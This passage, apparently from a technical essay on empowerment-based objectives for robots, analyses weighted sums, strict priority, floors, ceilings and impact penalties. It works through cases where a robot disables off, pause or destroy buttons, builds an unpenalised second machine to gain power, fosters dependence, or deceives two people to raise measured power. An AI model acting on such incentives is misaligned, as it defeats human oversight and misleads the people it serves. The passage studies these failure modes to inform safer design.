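A larger transfer weight delays this. If $w_t$ is ten times $w_r$, the robot keeps the switch until it has 40 bits of empowerment, or about a trillion outcomes, but ten independent joints with 16 positions each are enough to reach that. The human term can also delay it. If the person can see whether the robot is running, the switch may also add up to one bit to their empowerment, and with all three weights equal, the balance moves from $n = 16$ to $n = 256$.

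The balance also depends on the probability $p$ that people use the switch. The transfer term measures what the person could do, so it stays at one bit whatever $p$ is. With equal weights, the robot disables the switch once it has more than 100 bits of empowerment if $p = 0.01$, or more than 2 bits if $p = 0.5$. The protection is therefore weakest when the robot expects people to switch it off, which is when they are most likely to need the switch.

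Other ways of controlling the robot can make the off switch add almost nothing to transfer empowerment. If the robot reliably obeys 16 gestures, each with a distinct result, the person has 4 bits of transfer empowerment. Adding the off switch makes 17 outcomes, or about 4.09 bits, so the switch contributes only 0.09 bits. At $p = 0.25$ and equal weights, even a robot with two outcomes of its own would gain more than that by disabling the switch. The transfer term rewards the robot for being easy to direct in general, which doesn't require that the person be able to stop it.

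Salge and Polani's simulations show a mild version of this. In the shutdown-zone simulation, the transfer term gave the robot a reason to stay near the edge of the zone. When they then had the robot copy the person's movements whenever the person was in view, transfer empowerment became highest at a distance, where the robot could see and copy the person without being shut down. A robot maximising it would remain responsive but keep out of reach of the shutdown.

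The game companion's version of the term is worse for this purpose because it rewards the robot's influence on the person. A robot that is off has no influence, so the term adds to the robot's incentive to disable its off switch.

### Fixed weights on a more capable robot

Extra capability is not bad for people in itself. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* describes two simulated pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon, each able to turn only its own hinge. When each maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to hold itself upright while the tendon restrained the other. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright. When one pendulum instead maximised the other's empowerment, making the helper stronger let the other get upright with less strength of its own.

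Each pendulum maximised one agent's empowerment, whereas a robot with a weighted sum maximises a combination of its own empowerment and a person's. It may help the person while that is the best way to raise the total. With the same objective, it may then start to compete with them when an upgrade lets it raise the total more by empowering itself.

Fixed weights can guarantee that the robot's gains never outweigh a loss of a given size to the person, if the designer can limit how much empowerment the robot could ever gain. A robot with five possible actions per step and a horizon of ten steps has at most about 23 bits of empowerment. If the human weight is 24 times the robot's own, no gain in the robot's empowerment can outweigh the person's loss of a full bit. But a robot with 1,000 actions per step and a horizon of 100 steps could have up to 997 bits. At the same weights, that could outweigh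 a loss of about 41 bits, far more than the 6.49 bits the person got from 89 units of fuel.

The designer could instead divide the robot's empowerment by its largest possible value, so that the robot's term always lies between 0 and 1. In the fuel example, also dividing the person's empowerment by its maximum would cancel $k$ and keep the robot at 9 units however capable it became. The designer would have to recalculate the robot's maximum whenever the robot improved, because a robot that found a better tool or learned a new skill between recalculations would have the same advantage as before.

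Another option is to stop treating every bit as interchangeable. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, set out conditions for combining the power of several people. One of them, "Limited Trade-Off", requires that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to another who started with equal power. They measure a person's power $I$ by the goals the person can attain, also in bits, and combine it across people as

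$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{\text{people}} 2^{-\xi I}.$$

With $\xi = 1$ and two people with 3 bits each, $P = 2$. If one of them loses half a bit, raising the other to about 3.77 bits restores $P$ to 2. If one of them loses a whole bit, that person's term alone is $1/4$, which was the entire sum before the loss, so no finite gain to the other can bring $P$ back to 2.

Heitzig and Potham apply this condition to trade-offs between people, and their objective has no term for the robot's own power. A weighted sum of the robot's and the person's empowerment does not meet the condition. If both weights are positive, a large enough gain in the robot's empowerment outweighs the loss of all the person's empowerment. Increasing $w_h$ raises the gain required, but a more capable robot can achieve larger gains.

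## Strict priority for humans, guaranteed floors and ceilings

A designer can rule out such trades by ranking the terms instead of adding them. Under strict priority, the robot compares its options by the person's empowerment and considers its own only to break exact ties. Mathematicians call this rule lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

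Under strict priority, the robot's capability has no effect on the trade. In the fuel example, a robot that ranks the person first leaves them all 98 units, whether $k$ is 1 or 1,000. Strict priority can also protect the off switch better than a weighted sum does. When the robot already obeyed 16 gestures, the switch added only 0.09 bits to the person's influence over it. If the designer ranks that influence above the robot's own empowerment, 0.09 bits is enough for the robot to leave the switch working, unless disabling it would increase the person's influence in some other way.

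*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives objectives of this kind from the axioms of decision theory. It suggests them for critical safety requirements and compares them with Asimov's laws. It also points out that an agent with this ranking prefers an infinitesimal gain on the first objective to a large gain on the second.

Salge and Polani reject strict priority because they expect that some small difference in human empowerment will nearly always exist, so the robot would maximise human empowerment and ignore everything else. Suppose a robot with a low battery can wait at its charger or in the hall, and waiting in the hall gives the person 0.001 bits more empowerment within the horizon. The robot waits in the hall until its battery is flat, which is what the designer added the self-empowerment term to prevent.

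Exact ties occur in simple worlds. In Salge and Polani's laser simulation, all distant positions of the robot were equally good for the person, so the self-empowerment term alone would determine which one the robot chose, even if the designer wanted that term to count for very little. A longer horizon leaves fewer ties, and if the robot estimates human empowerment by random sampling, sampling error will break most of the rest.

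With a short horizon, the ranking also makes the robot refuse to scratch one person to save every robot on earth, if the scratch lowers that person's empowerment at all. Salge and Polani point out that losing the robots would reduce human empowerment over a longer period, because fewer robots would be left to protect people and rebuilding them would take productive work. With a long enough horizon, the human term alone therefore favours the scratch.

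Strict priority works better when the higher-ranked requirement is yes-or-no. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above the robot's task. Most of the time nobody has given that instruction, so the robot's options tie on obedience and the robot chooses by how well each one serves its task. The paper concedes that the method becomes much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain. One reason is that the robot must then compare probabilities of obeying, which are seldom equal. An option with a 99.9999% chance of obeying ranks above one with 99.9998%, however much worse it is for the task.

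*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five terms: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, a task reward with an upper limit. The robot's own power is not among them. The design enforces the ranking by separating the weights, which works only because the task reward is limited. Similarly, if a robot's empowerment is at most about 23 bits, weighting human empowerment about 2,322 times as heavily would make any human loss of 0.01 bits or more outweigh any gain to the robot. The robot's gains could still outweigh smaller human losses.

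### How a small tolerance adds up

A designer might welcome that leeway, because it lets the robot's own empowerment affect its choices again. If the robot may treat all options within 0.01 bits of the best one for the person as equal, it can go to its charger. The person loses at most about 0.7% of their distinguishable outcomes, which nobody is likely to notice.

But the robot makes a new choice at every step. If each choice lowers the person's empowerment by 0.01 bits, 1,000 steps lower it by 10 bits. At one step per second, a person who began with 1,024 distinguishable outcomes would have only one left in less than 17 minutes.

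The loss adds up only if the robot cannot quickly reverse it, as when fuel is spent, a wall is demolished or someone stops practising a skill. At each step, the rule compares the robot's choice with the best it could do for the person from the current state. If the best option would restore 0.02 bits, the robot must restore at least 0.01. If the best option would restore only 0.004 bits, the robot may take away another 0.006. If that happens at every step, the person loses 6 bits in 1,000 steps.

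Suppose three options give the person 3.000, 2.992 and 2.984 bits of empowerment, and the robot's own empowerment is lowest in the first and highest in the third. The rule lets the robot move from the first to the second and from the second to the third, because each move lowers the person's empowerment by 0.008 bits. It forbids a direct move from the first to the third, a loss of 0.016 bits. The robot can therefore reach a forbidden result in two permitted moves.

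Comparing whole plans instead of single steps doesn't stop losses from adding up if the robot replans at each step and gets a new allowance each time. To make the rule a floor, the designer has to count all losses against one fixed reference, so that the robot may take the person at most 0.01 bits below their starting level in total.

### A floor under human power

With a floor, the robot may pursue its objective in any way that leaves human power at or above a stated level. In the fuel example, where $h$ units give the person $\log_2(1+h)$ bits, a floor of 4 bits leaves them at least 15 units. If the robot maximises only its own term above the floor, it takes the other 83 of the 98 units.

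The person keeps those 15 units however capable the robot becomes, whereas the weighted sum left them nothing at $k = 1{,}000$. But the person is worse off under this rule when the robot is weak, since the weighted sum left them 89 units at $k = 1$. The designer can combine the two rules by adding the floor to the weighted sum. The robot then takes 9 units at $k = 1$ and 52 at $k = 10$, as before. At $k = 100$ it would have taken 91, but the floor limits it to 83.

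A fixed floor does not rise with the supply. If there are 9,998 units instead of 98, the person still keeps 15 and the robot takes 9,983. The person's share falls from about 15% to 0.15%, although their measured power stays at 4 bits. They also depend on a much more powerful robot to keep respecting the floor.

A floor is harder to specify when outcomes depend on chance. The usual formal framework, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes as an alternative to ranking, places constraints on expected values. A gamble that gives the person 8 bits half the time and nothing the other half has an expected value of 4 bits, so it meets a 4-bit floor. Requiring 4 bits in every possible outcome would rule out the gamble, but it would also rule out almost every other action, because most actions carry some remote chance of harm. A designer might instead allow a 1% chance of falling below the floor. But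 if the robot takes an independent 1% risk at each step, the chance that it breaches the floor at least once in 100 steps is about 63%.

Sometimes the robot cannot meet the floor. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term human power never decrease, or never fall below its initial level, and warn that this might make the problem infeasible. If a storm destroys all but 10 units of fuel, no division gives the person 15. If two people each have a floor of 6 bits, they need 63 units each, or 126 in total, but there are only 98. The designer then has to specify what the robot should do when every action breaks the rule. Stopping could be the worst choice, because people may need help most then. Telling the robot to get as close to the floor as it can brings back strict priority, at least until human power recovers.

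Heitzig and Potham instead build some protection into the objective itself, through the parameter $\xi$ in their formula for combining people's power, $P = -\log_2 \sum 2^{-\xi I}$. If one person and $m$ others each have 1 bit, the sum is $(m+1)2^{-\xi}$, and the first person's term alone becomes 1 if they lose their bit. No gain to the others can make up for that loss when

$$m \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

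At $\xi = 1$, this protects a person's last bit against gains to one other person, and at $\xi = 3$ against gains to seven. Protecting it against gains to a million others takes a $\xi$ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. But the formula guarantees nobody a particular level of power. It ranks options without forbidding any, so the robot always has a best option.

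### Where to set the floor

The simplest reference is the level people have today. A floor at that level protects someone who already has 49 units (about 5.64 bits) from ending up worse off. But it guarantees only one bit to someone who has one unit today, even if the robot later finds thousands of units. It also makes the robot responsible for losses that would have happened anyway, such as those from the storm.

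Setting the floor at the level people would have without the robot avoids this, because the storm would have destroyed the fuel in that case too. But the robot has to estimate what would have happened without it, and "without the robot" could mean either that it stops helping now or that it never arrived. In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, a person has $y$ bits while the robot is helping and a smaller number, $x$, while it is not. If the floor is $x$, the robot is allowed to withdraw all its help. If the person has come to rely on the robot and forgotten how to work the pump, $x$ has fallen, and so has the floor. The designer could instead use the power the person would have had if the robot had never arrived, but this becomes harder to estimate every year.

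A guaranteed share grows with the supply. If the person must have at least half the fuel, they keep at least 49 of 98 units, or 4,999 of 9,998. But the designer has to define the share in fuel rather than in bits. All 9,998 units would give the person about 13.3 bits, but they would need only 99 units, about 1% of the fuel, to get half as many bits.

The designer could also require the person to have at least as much power as the robot. At $k = 1$, this divides the 98 units equally. At $k = 10$, the robot could not hold even one unit, because one unit would give it 10 bits and the remaining 97 would give the person only about 6.6. This protects the person strongly, but a robot that people had made more capable to get more help from it would have to stop using fuel.

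### A ceiling on the self-empowerment term

A ceiling limits the reward for the robot's own empowerment instead. With a ceiling of 4 bits, the robot gets no extra reward for empowerment beyond 4 bits. At $k = 1$, it needs 15 units of fuel to reach the ceiling, so it can leave the person 83 of 98 units, or 9,983 of 9,998. At $k = 10$, it needs only one unit. A more capable robot therefore needs less from people, whereas under the weighted sum it took more.

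The ceiling limits how much empowerment the robot seeks, but not how hard it will work to keep that empowerment. Suppose a robot with a ceiling of 3 bits has all 3 as long as at least one of its batteries works, and none otherwise. Each battery independently has a 10% chance of failing. With one battery, the robot's expected empowerment is 2.7 bits. A second battery raises this to 2.97 and a third to 2.997. Every spare raises the expected value, even though the robot is already at its ceiling while the first battery works. If the objective subtracts 0.001 bits for each spare, the robot collects three of them, and it would collect more if the penalty were small enough.

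The same reasoning applies to guards, locked doors and knowledge of what people intend to do. Each makes the robot's score less likely to fall later, even though none raises it today.

Whether the ceiling protects the off switch depends on when the robot accounts for the risk of being switched off. Suppose a robot has 1,024 distinguishable outcomes, which give it 10 bits of empowerment, and a ceiling of 3 bits. Let $p$ be the probability that someone will switch it off before it can act. If the robot includes this risk before applying the ceiling, its empowerment is $10(1-p)$ bits. This stays above the ceiling until $p$ exceeds 0.7, so the robot has no reason to interfere with the switch at any lower risk.

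If the robot instead applies the ceiling to each state it might end up in and then averages the results, it scores 3 for being on and 0 for being off. The average is $3(1-p)$, so disabling the switch gains $3p$, which is 0.75 bits at $p = 0.25$ and 0.03 bits at $p = 0.01$. A greedy maximiser averages this way when an action could lead to several states, and so does a planner that looks beyond the horizon of the empowerment calculation. The designer can't rely on the ceiling without checking which calculation the robot performs.

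A ceiling on the self-empowerment term does not limit the task reward. If the task reward grows with each parcel delivered, the robot still has a reason to acquire whatever helps it deliver more.

### Penalising changes in what the robot can achieve

A designer can also penalise the robot for becoming more powerful, whatever its reason. Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an agent might avoid side effects by keeping its empowerment low. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, objected that empowerment depends too much on how the designer defines the actions. For example, a robot that moves one metre per action can reach more places in ten actions than the same robot moving one centimetre per action.

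Their alternative, attainable utility preservation, measures how well the robot could achieve a set of other goals. The designer supplies these auxiliary goals, which can be random. The robot's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the robot could collect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then pursued only that goal. Suppose the courier could score 5 on each of two auxiliary goals if it waited, and taking a master key would raise these scores to 8 and 6. The total change is 4 and the total score for waiting is 10, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty is about 0.27.

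The formula penalises losses because the robot might destroy something it will need once people have corrected its task. It also penalises gains, to discourage the robot from evading shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, a robot that hides from its operators can achieve more than one that does nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In each, an agent could take a direct route to its reward and cause a side effect. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps, saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet that was already moving. The agents had no information identifying these as side effects.

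| Version of the agent | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Full method, comparing outcomes nine steps ahead | None |
| Penalty on losses only | Off switch |
| Comparison with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Comparison with never having acted | Vase |
| Comparison one step ahead | Off switch |

The agent with no penalty also had no self-empowerment term, and it disabled the off switch because that was the only way to reach its goal. The agent using the full method accepted shutdown and gave up the reward. This is better evidence about off switches than the empowerment experiments, because none of the agents in those experiments could have disabled one.

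The failures are also relevant to choosing a floor. An agent that compared everything with the starting state blocked the pallet to stop the world from changing. Another agent compared everything with a world in which it had never acted. It saved the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. The full method avoids both failures by comparing, at each step, with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

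Looking only one step ahead made the penalty for disabling the switch far too small, because an agent that can still disable the switch on the next step loses almost nothing by waiting. For an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent is on, with a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now instead of one step later changes the total by 1, whereas disabling it instead of being switched off changes the total by 250. The nine-step comparison detects this larger change, but for the same reason a robot could escape most of the penalty if its operators planned to switch it off after the comparison ends.

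Another objection, from Heitzig and Potham, is that the method measures what the agent can do rather than what people can do. A robot could lock someone out of a room without penalty if the room has no bearing on its auxiliary goals. The robot is also never penalized for doing nothing, even when a person is relying on it to open a door.

A capable robot might also avoid the penalty by building a second machine with the same task and no penalty. Building it incurs little penalty if the robot's own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals stays the same. The second machine can then gain power freely while the first robot does nothing and incurs no penalty. If necessary, the second machine can restrain the first robot to keep that robot's measured abilities constant.

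Turner later reported conservative behaviour in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. These environments are still simulations. Turner presents the method in his thesis as a way to limit an agent's impact while alignment remains unsolved.

The penalty also directly counteracts a self-empowerment term. Suppose the robot's reward rises by 0.01 for each extra bit of empowerment, and taking the master key adds ten bits. Taking the key then adds 0.1 to the reward, but the penalty subtracts 0.27, so the robot leaves the key alone, as it would have without the empowerment term.

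## Removing the self term and letting human power justify the robot's own

A designer who needs a penalty to cancel the self-empowerment term could leave the term out instead. The robot's objective would then contain only people's power, and the robot would keep itself running or acquire tools only when doing so gave people more power. Without the term, though, something else has to stop the robot from toppling over, running out of charge or drifting away from the people it serves.

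### Self-preservation without a self term

Human empowerment might be enough by itself. As the example of losing every robot on earth showed, a robot that looks far enough ahead has a reason to survive even if only human empowerment counts, because it helps to protect people. Salge and Polani also observe that people are more able to act when a robot reacts to them predictably, so human empowerment rewards some responsiveness without a separate transfer term. These two points lead to the conjecture that self-preservation and responsiveness would both emerge from human empowerment over a long enough horizon.

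The horizon matters because the robot's help often comes long after the effort of staying ready. Suppose the robot with a low battery waits in the hall, where it gives a person 0.001 bits more empowerment, instead of going to its charger. If the battery will last 200 steps, the robot foresees no loss from waiting when it looks 50 steps ahead, but it does when it looks 500 steps ahead and expects the person to need it after step 200.

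Self-preservation of this sort depends on how useful the robot is. Suppose a person has $y$ bits of empowerment while the robot is working and $x$ bits while it is off, and the chance of a shutdown is $p$. Disabling the off switch raises the person's average empowerment by

$$p\,(y-x),$$

whereas under a self-empowerment term it raised the robot's own score by $p\log_2 n$. If the robot has 10 bits of its own and its help adds 2 bits to the person's, then at $p = 0.25$ the incentive falls from 2.5 bits to 0.5. An upgrade that takes the robot to 20 bits without making it more helpful would double the first figure and leave the second unchanged. The working switch can also add up to one bit to the person's empowerment, which here is enough to make the robot leave it alone. But if the robot's help adds 8 bits, disabling the switch gains 2 bits and the robot has a reason to do it.

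One argument for keeping some self-empowerment is that even an altruistic robot would probably need it to get started. A robot that has only begun to learn can't yet do anything for people, and it doesn't know which skills they will need. Rewarding its own empowerment would give it a reason to practise moving, handling objects and finding its way around. Human empowerment could then take over as its main goal.

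Learning needs some drive to explore, but a robot can try actions at random or earn a reward for improving its predictions, without earning one for control. If the designer does reward control and later removes that reward, the habits it taught may persist. A small experiment has looked at whether a robot can learn useful skills from a human-power objective alone.

### From attainable goals to long-term power

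Heitzig and Potham designed such an objective in 2025 and tested it in a simulation. In 2026, they derived a revised version from conditions they think a measure of human power should meet. The robot has no task and no reward for its own power. It also does not try to infer what people currently want, because Heitzig and Potham consider people's goals changeable and impossible to identify reliably from behaviour.

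Heitzig and Potham chose not to use channel capacity because it has no clear interpretation as the ability to attain goals. A person facing a panel of 1,024 unlabelled buttons, each producing a different outcome, has 10 bits of empowerment but no idea which button to press for the outcome they want. Heitzig and Potham's measure takes this ignorance into account, and it has four steps.

**Capability for one goal.** A goal $g$ is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. If the present state $s$ is in that set, the person's capability for the goal is 1. If the world has reached a final state outside it, the capability is 0. Otherwise,

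$$C_g(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$, slightly below 1, discounts goals that take longer to reach. The average assumes that the person acts as someone with that goal would, mistakes included, and that the robot follows its own policy. If the garden is two steps away and $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a person who never goes wrong has a capability of 0.81 for being there. If they have a 10% chance of locking themselves out on the way, it falls to about 0.73.

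**One person's power.** The robot adds up these capabilities over all the goals a person might have:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable control. If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and their power is 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, the sum is $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$ and their power is 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. With the unlabelled panel, the person has a 1/1,024 probability of achieving each goal, so their power is −10 bits. Labelling the buttons would raise it to 10 bits if they never pressed the wrong one, ignoring the delay.

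The measure also discourages the robot from overwhelming people with choices. In one model, the person is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the option they want as any other particular option. At $\zeta = 2$, the person's power is highest with about $e^{\beta}-1$ options. For $\beta = 3$ that is 19 options, which give the person about 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options they would have 6.6 bits of empowerment but only 1.5 bits of power, because they would pick the one they want only about 17% of the time.

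The robot combines people's power at a given moment with the formula $P = -\log_2 \sum 2^{-\xi I}$, which gives the most weight to the people with the least power. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 and 4 bits have a combined power of about 1.68. If the robot moves one bit from the second person to the first, their combined power rises to 2. This weighting usually leads the robot to divide resources equally, but not always. If a person's power in bits is the square of the resources they hold, the robot gives everything to one person when there is only one unit to share, but divides the resources equally when there are four.

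**Power over time.** Finally, the robot converts each moment's power into a shortfall, $2^{-\eta P}$, which is large when people have little power. It adds up the shortfalls, with later ones discounted by $\gamma_r$, and averages over what might happen. In the simplest version,

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ and no discounting, two moments at 3 bits each give a total shortfall of 0.25, while one moment at 1 bit and another at 5 give 0.53. The robot therefore prefers the steady 3 bits, even though both cases total 6 bits. It chooses actions by soft maximisation of $L$.

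The robot's own abilities enter these formulas only through what people can achieve while it acts. A spare battery or a set of keys has value only if it changes $C_g$ for somebody.

### A robot that fetched a key

The 2025 experiment used a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door that only the robot could open separated the person from their goal, a green square. The robot had no information about the square and treated every open cell as a possible goal.

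Heitzig and Potham trained the robot in two phases. In the first, it learned to predict how a person would head for each possible cell. In the second, it used those predictions to estimate the person's power, which was its only reward. They set $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$ and $\eta = 1.1$, and used discount factors of 0.99 to make both the robot and the person farsighted. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points.

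In all five runs, the robot went to the key, picked it up, took it to the door, unlocked it and then moved out of the person's way. The key was a resource, and the robot acquired it only because the person could reach more cells afterwards. The robot received no reward for having the key or for its own freedom of movement. This is some evidence that the robot does not need self-empowerment at the start, because random exploration was enough to find a sequence of several steps.

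The evidence is limited to one tiny map. The robot could not break down or run out of power, so the experiment did not test whether self-preservation emerges. The robot also could not gain anything at the person's expense, and there was no off switch. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and relies on informal predictions and proofs about toy models.

### Commands, commitments and second thoughts

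The best support for the responsiveness half of the conjecture comes from toy models. In one from 2025, the robot can do either task A or task B, and a person may want either. If the robot picks a task itself, the person can attain only that goal and has 0 bits of power. If it offers two unlabelled buttons, one for each task, the person has to guess, so each goal has a probability of 1/2 and their power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and binds itself to do the task the person selects, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit. The robot therefore commits itself to obeying, although its objective doesn't reward obedience.

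The robot may also ask for confirmation. In the 2026 model, a person makes an error 10% of the time, both when giving a command and when confirming it, and each step of delay multiplies a goal's value by 0.99. The person's capability for each of two tasks is about 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks once first. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because the person is more likely to reject a correct command by mistake and have to start over. Heitzig and Potham point out that an empowerment maximiser would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity does not reflect such mistakes.

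People sometimes want to give up options, and a robot that maximises their empowerment may prevent this. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues (2020) trained an assistant with a mixture of task reward and human empowerment to help a pilot land a simulated spacecraft. When empowerment had too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air can still reach more places than one that has landed.

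Heitzig and Potham's measure reduces this problem. If landing is among the pilot's possible goals, a pilot who cannot land has no capability for that goal. But landing still removes later choices, so a robot that cares about future power has a reason to delay. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will eventually obey, because otherwise the pilot would never have had the option to land. In the confirmation model, this holds only if the robot committed to obeying before it heard the command.

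The robot may withhold a choice that would end nearly all of a person's power. In a 2025 model, a robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person can attain 100 goals while awake but only one in a coma, and having the pill counts as at most one further goal. The robot hands it over only if it expects the chance of the person taking it to be below about one in a million per step. This protects people from a terrible mistake, but the robot would also withhold the pill from someone who had carefully considered the decision to take it.

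### Pause and destroy buttons

The self-preservation half of the conjecture also holds in these models, including resistance to shutdown. In the 2026 version, the robot has a pause button, which the person can press again to restart it, and a destroy button. The robot can enable or disable both without penalty. A working button adds to the person's power because it lets them attain another goal, but a robot that is paused or destroyed can't help with anything else.

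Heitzig and Potham give the person a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and set $\gamma_r = 0.99$. Their calculation treats these figures as effective numbers of attainable goals, before the logarithm, so the robot's help is worth only about 0.15 bits. With $\xi$ and $\eta$ at 1, the shortfall is 1 divided by the number of goals. If both buttons are disabled, it is 1/100 at every step. If the pause button works and the robot expects to be paused with probability $p$ at each step, the average is

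$$\frac{1-\gamma_r p}{101} + \frac{\gamma_r p}{91}.$$

At $p = 0.05$ this is 0.00995, slightly below 1/100, so the robot leaves the pause button working. At $p = 0.15$ it is 0.01006, so the robot disables it. The robot's choice changes at about $p = 0.09$, which agrees with the 1/11 that Heitzig and Potham found numerically.

The robot tolerates less pausing when the person depends on it more. With 100 goals attainable while it helps, the formula gives these limits:

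| Goals attainable without the robot | Highest chance of a pause per step at which it keeps the pause button |
|---|---|
| 99 | Any |
| 90 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.12% |

The robot has more reason to disable the destroy button because destruction is permanent. With 90 goals attainable without the robot and a 5% chance of a pause, it leaves the destroy button working only if it puts the chance of someone pressing it below about 0.09%. Even a robot whose help is worth nothing disables the button once that chance exceeds about 1%. Destroying that robot would leave the person with all 100 goals, but they could no longer pause it or decide not to destroy it, and the measure counts these as goals too. The robot can therefore have a reason to survive solely to preserve people's ability to switch it off and on.

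Heitzig and Potham say it is not clear whether such refusals are undesirable, because the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power as they measure it. In the model, however, people press the buttons at fixed rates, as if at random. In practice, people often stop a machine because they have noticed it doing harm. If the robot overestimates how much it helps, people may have more power without it even though it calculates that they would have less. It would then disable the buttons because of the error they were meant to correct. Frequent attempts to stop it would raise $p$ and give it more reason to resist, unless it also learned from them that its help was worth less than it thought.

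### Dependence on the robot

The number of goals a person can attain without the robot can change. If the robot always runs the pump, the person may forget how to run it, which gives the robot more reason to protect its buttons. The objective doesn't discourage this as long as the robot expects to keep running the pump, because the person's measured power includes the robot's help.

Suppose a person has 7 bits of power while the robot does everything, but only 1 bit if it breaks down. If the robot spends time teaching them, they have 6 bits while it works and 5 if it breaks down. A robot that expects never to fail prefers not to teach. With $\xi = \eta = 1$, the shortfall without teaching is $1/128$ while the robot works and $1/2$ after a breakdown. With teaching, it is $1/64$ while the robot works and $1/32$ after a breakdown. Teaching is therefore better if the robot expects to be broken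 more than about 1.6% of the time.

As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot plan as though it might fail. The designer wraps the robot's learned world model in a second model, which gives the robot a chance at each step of becoming defunct and doing nothing, either for a while or permanently. They suggest a chance greater than $1-\gamma_r$, which is 1% per step at $\gamma_r = 0.99$. Because this chance lies outside the learned part of the model, the robot would not unlearn it from experience, as the game companion could unlearn its trust in the player. If the designer fixes the chance, the robot also can't reduce it by protecting itself, so it has to prepare people for its absence.

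How much protection this gives depends on the rest of the model. The robot has to predict correctly that people will lose skills they don't practise. It also has to look far enough ahead for the benefit of teaching to outweigh the slower start.

### Changing what people believe about each other

A robot can also raise people's measured power by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with two people who each have a single goal and choose whether to cooperate or defect. These are the chances that each attains their goal:

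| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, since 1/3 is more than 1/6. Someone who expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting. If both have correct beliefs, one of them therefore cooperates and the other defects. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, their combined shortfall is

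$$1^{-2} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{-2} = 10.$$

Suppose the robot can instead convince each of them that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and the shortfall is $2 \times (3/4)^{-2}$, or about 3.6. The robot therefore deceives them both. Heitzig and Potham say the better total might justify the deception. The person who would have cooperated gains, but the chance of success for the one who would have defected falls from 1 to 3/4, and neither has agreed to be deceived.

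The measure allows this because it depends on whether people reach their goals, not whether their beliefs are true. False beliefs lower the score only when they make people less successful, as they usually would for someone trying to find a key or choose a medicine. The risk is greatest when people's interests partly conflict and better information would lead them to a worse joint result.

Heitzig and Potham propose subtracting a penalty for the difference between people's beliefs about each other's behaviour and the robot's predictions. In the example, each person is certain that the other will defect while the robot predicts that both will cooperate, so the difference is as large as it can be. The penalty would also reward the robot for sharing its predictions. It would not cover false beliefs about other things, such as how the robot works or what would happen if someone paused it. The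 designer would also need to choose the penalty's weight, and a large enough gain in measured power could outweigh any finite penalty.

A related worry is that the robot would try to change what people want, for example by persuading them to value power above everything else. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives it no direct reason to do so, because the objective counts every possible goal, whether or not anyone holds it. The robot may still influence how people think. In the 2025 model, a person's ability to choose well can depend on their situation, so the robot has a reason to create situations in which they choose better. Letting someone sleep before an important decision would do this, and steering them away from distracting company might too.

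### When the robot's power grows faster than people's

Even if the robot never deceives anyone or touches its buttons, it can end up with more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. In a simplified version, the robot can open a series of boxes full of switches, hand over switches and operate the ones it keeps, but it can't talk. Each switch controls a separate aspect of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that a person can read, and the robot can read the rest.

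A robot might open ten boxes that each contain five switches, two of which the person can use. It hands over those two before opening the next box, and keeps the other three because handing them over would take time without helping the person. At the end, the person controls 20 switches and the robot controls 30. The person has gained 20 bits of power if they can use all 20 switches reliably, while the robot has gained 30 bits of empowerment that its objective did not reward. If the objective had included a self-empowerment term, the robot would also have had a reason to keep some of the person's 20 switches.

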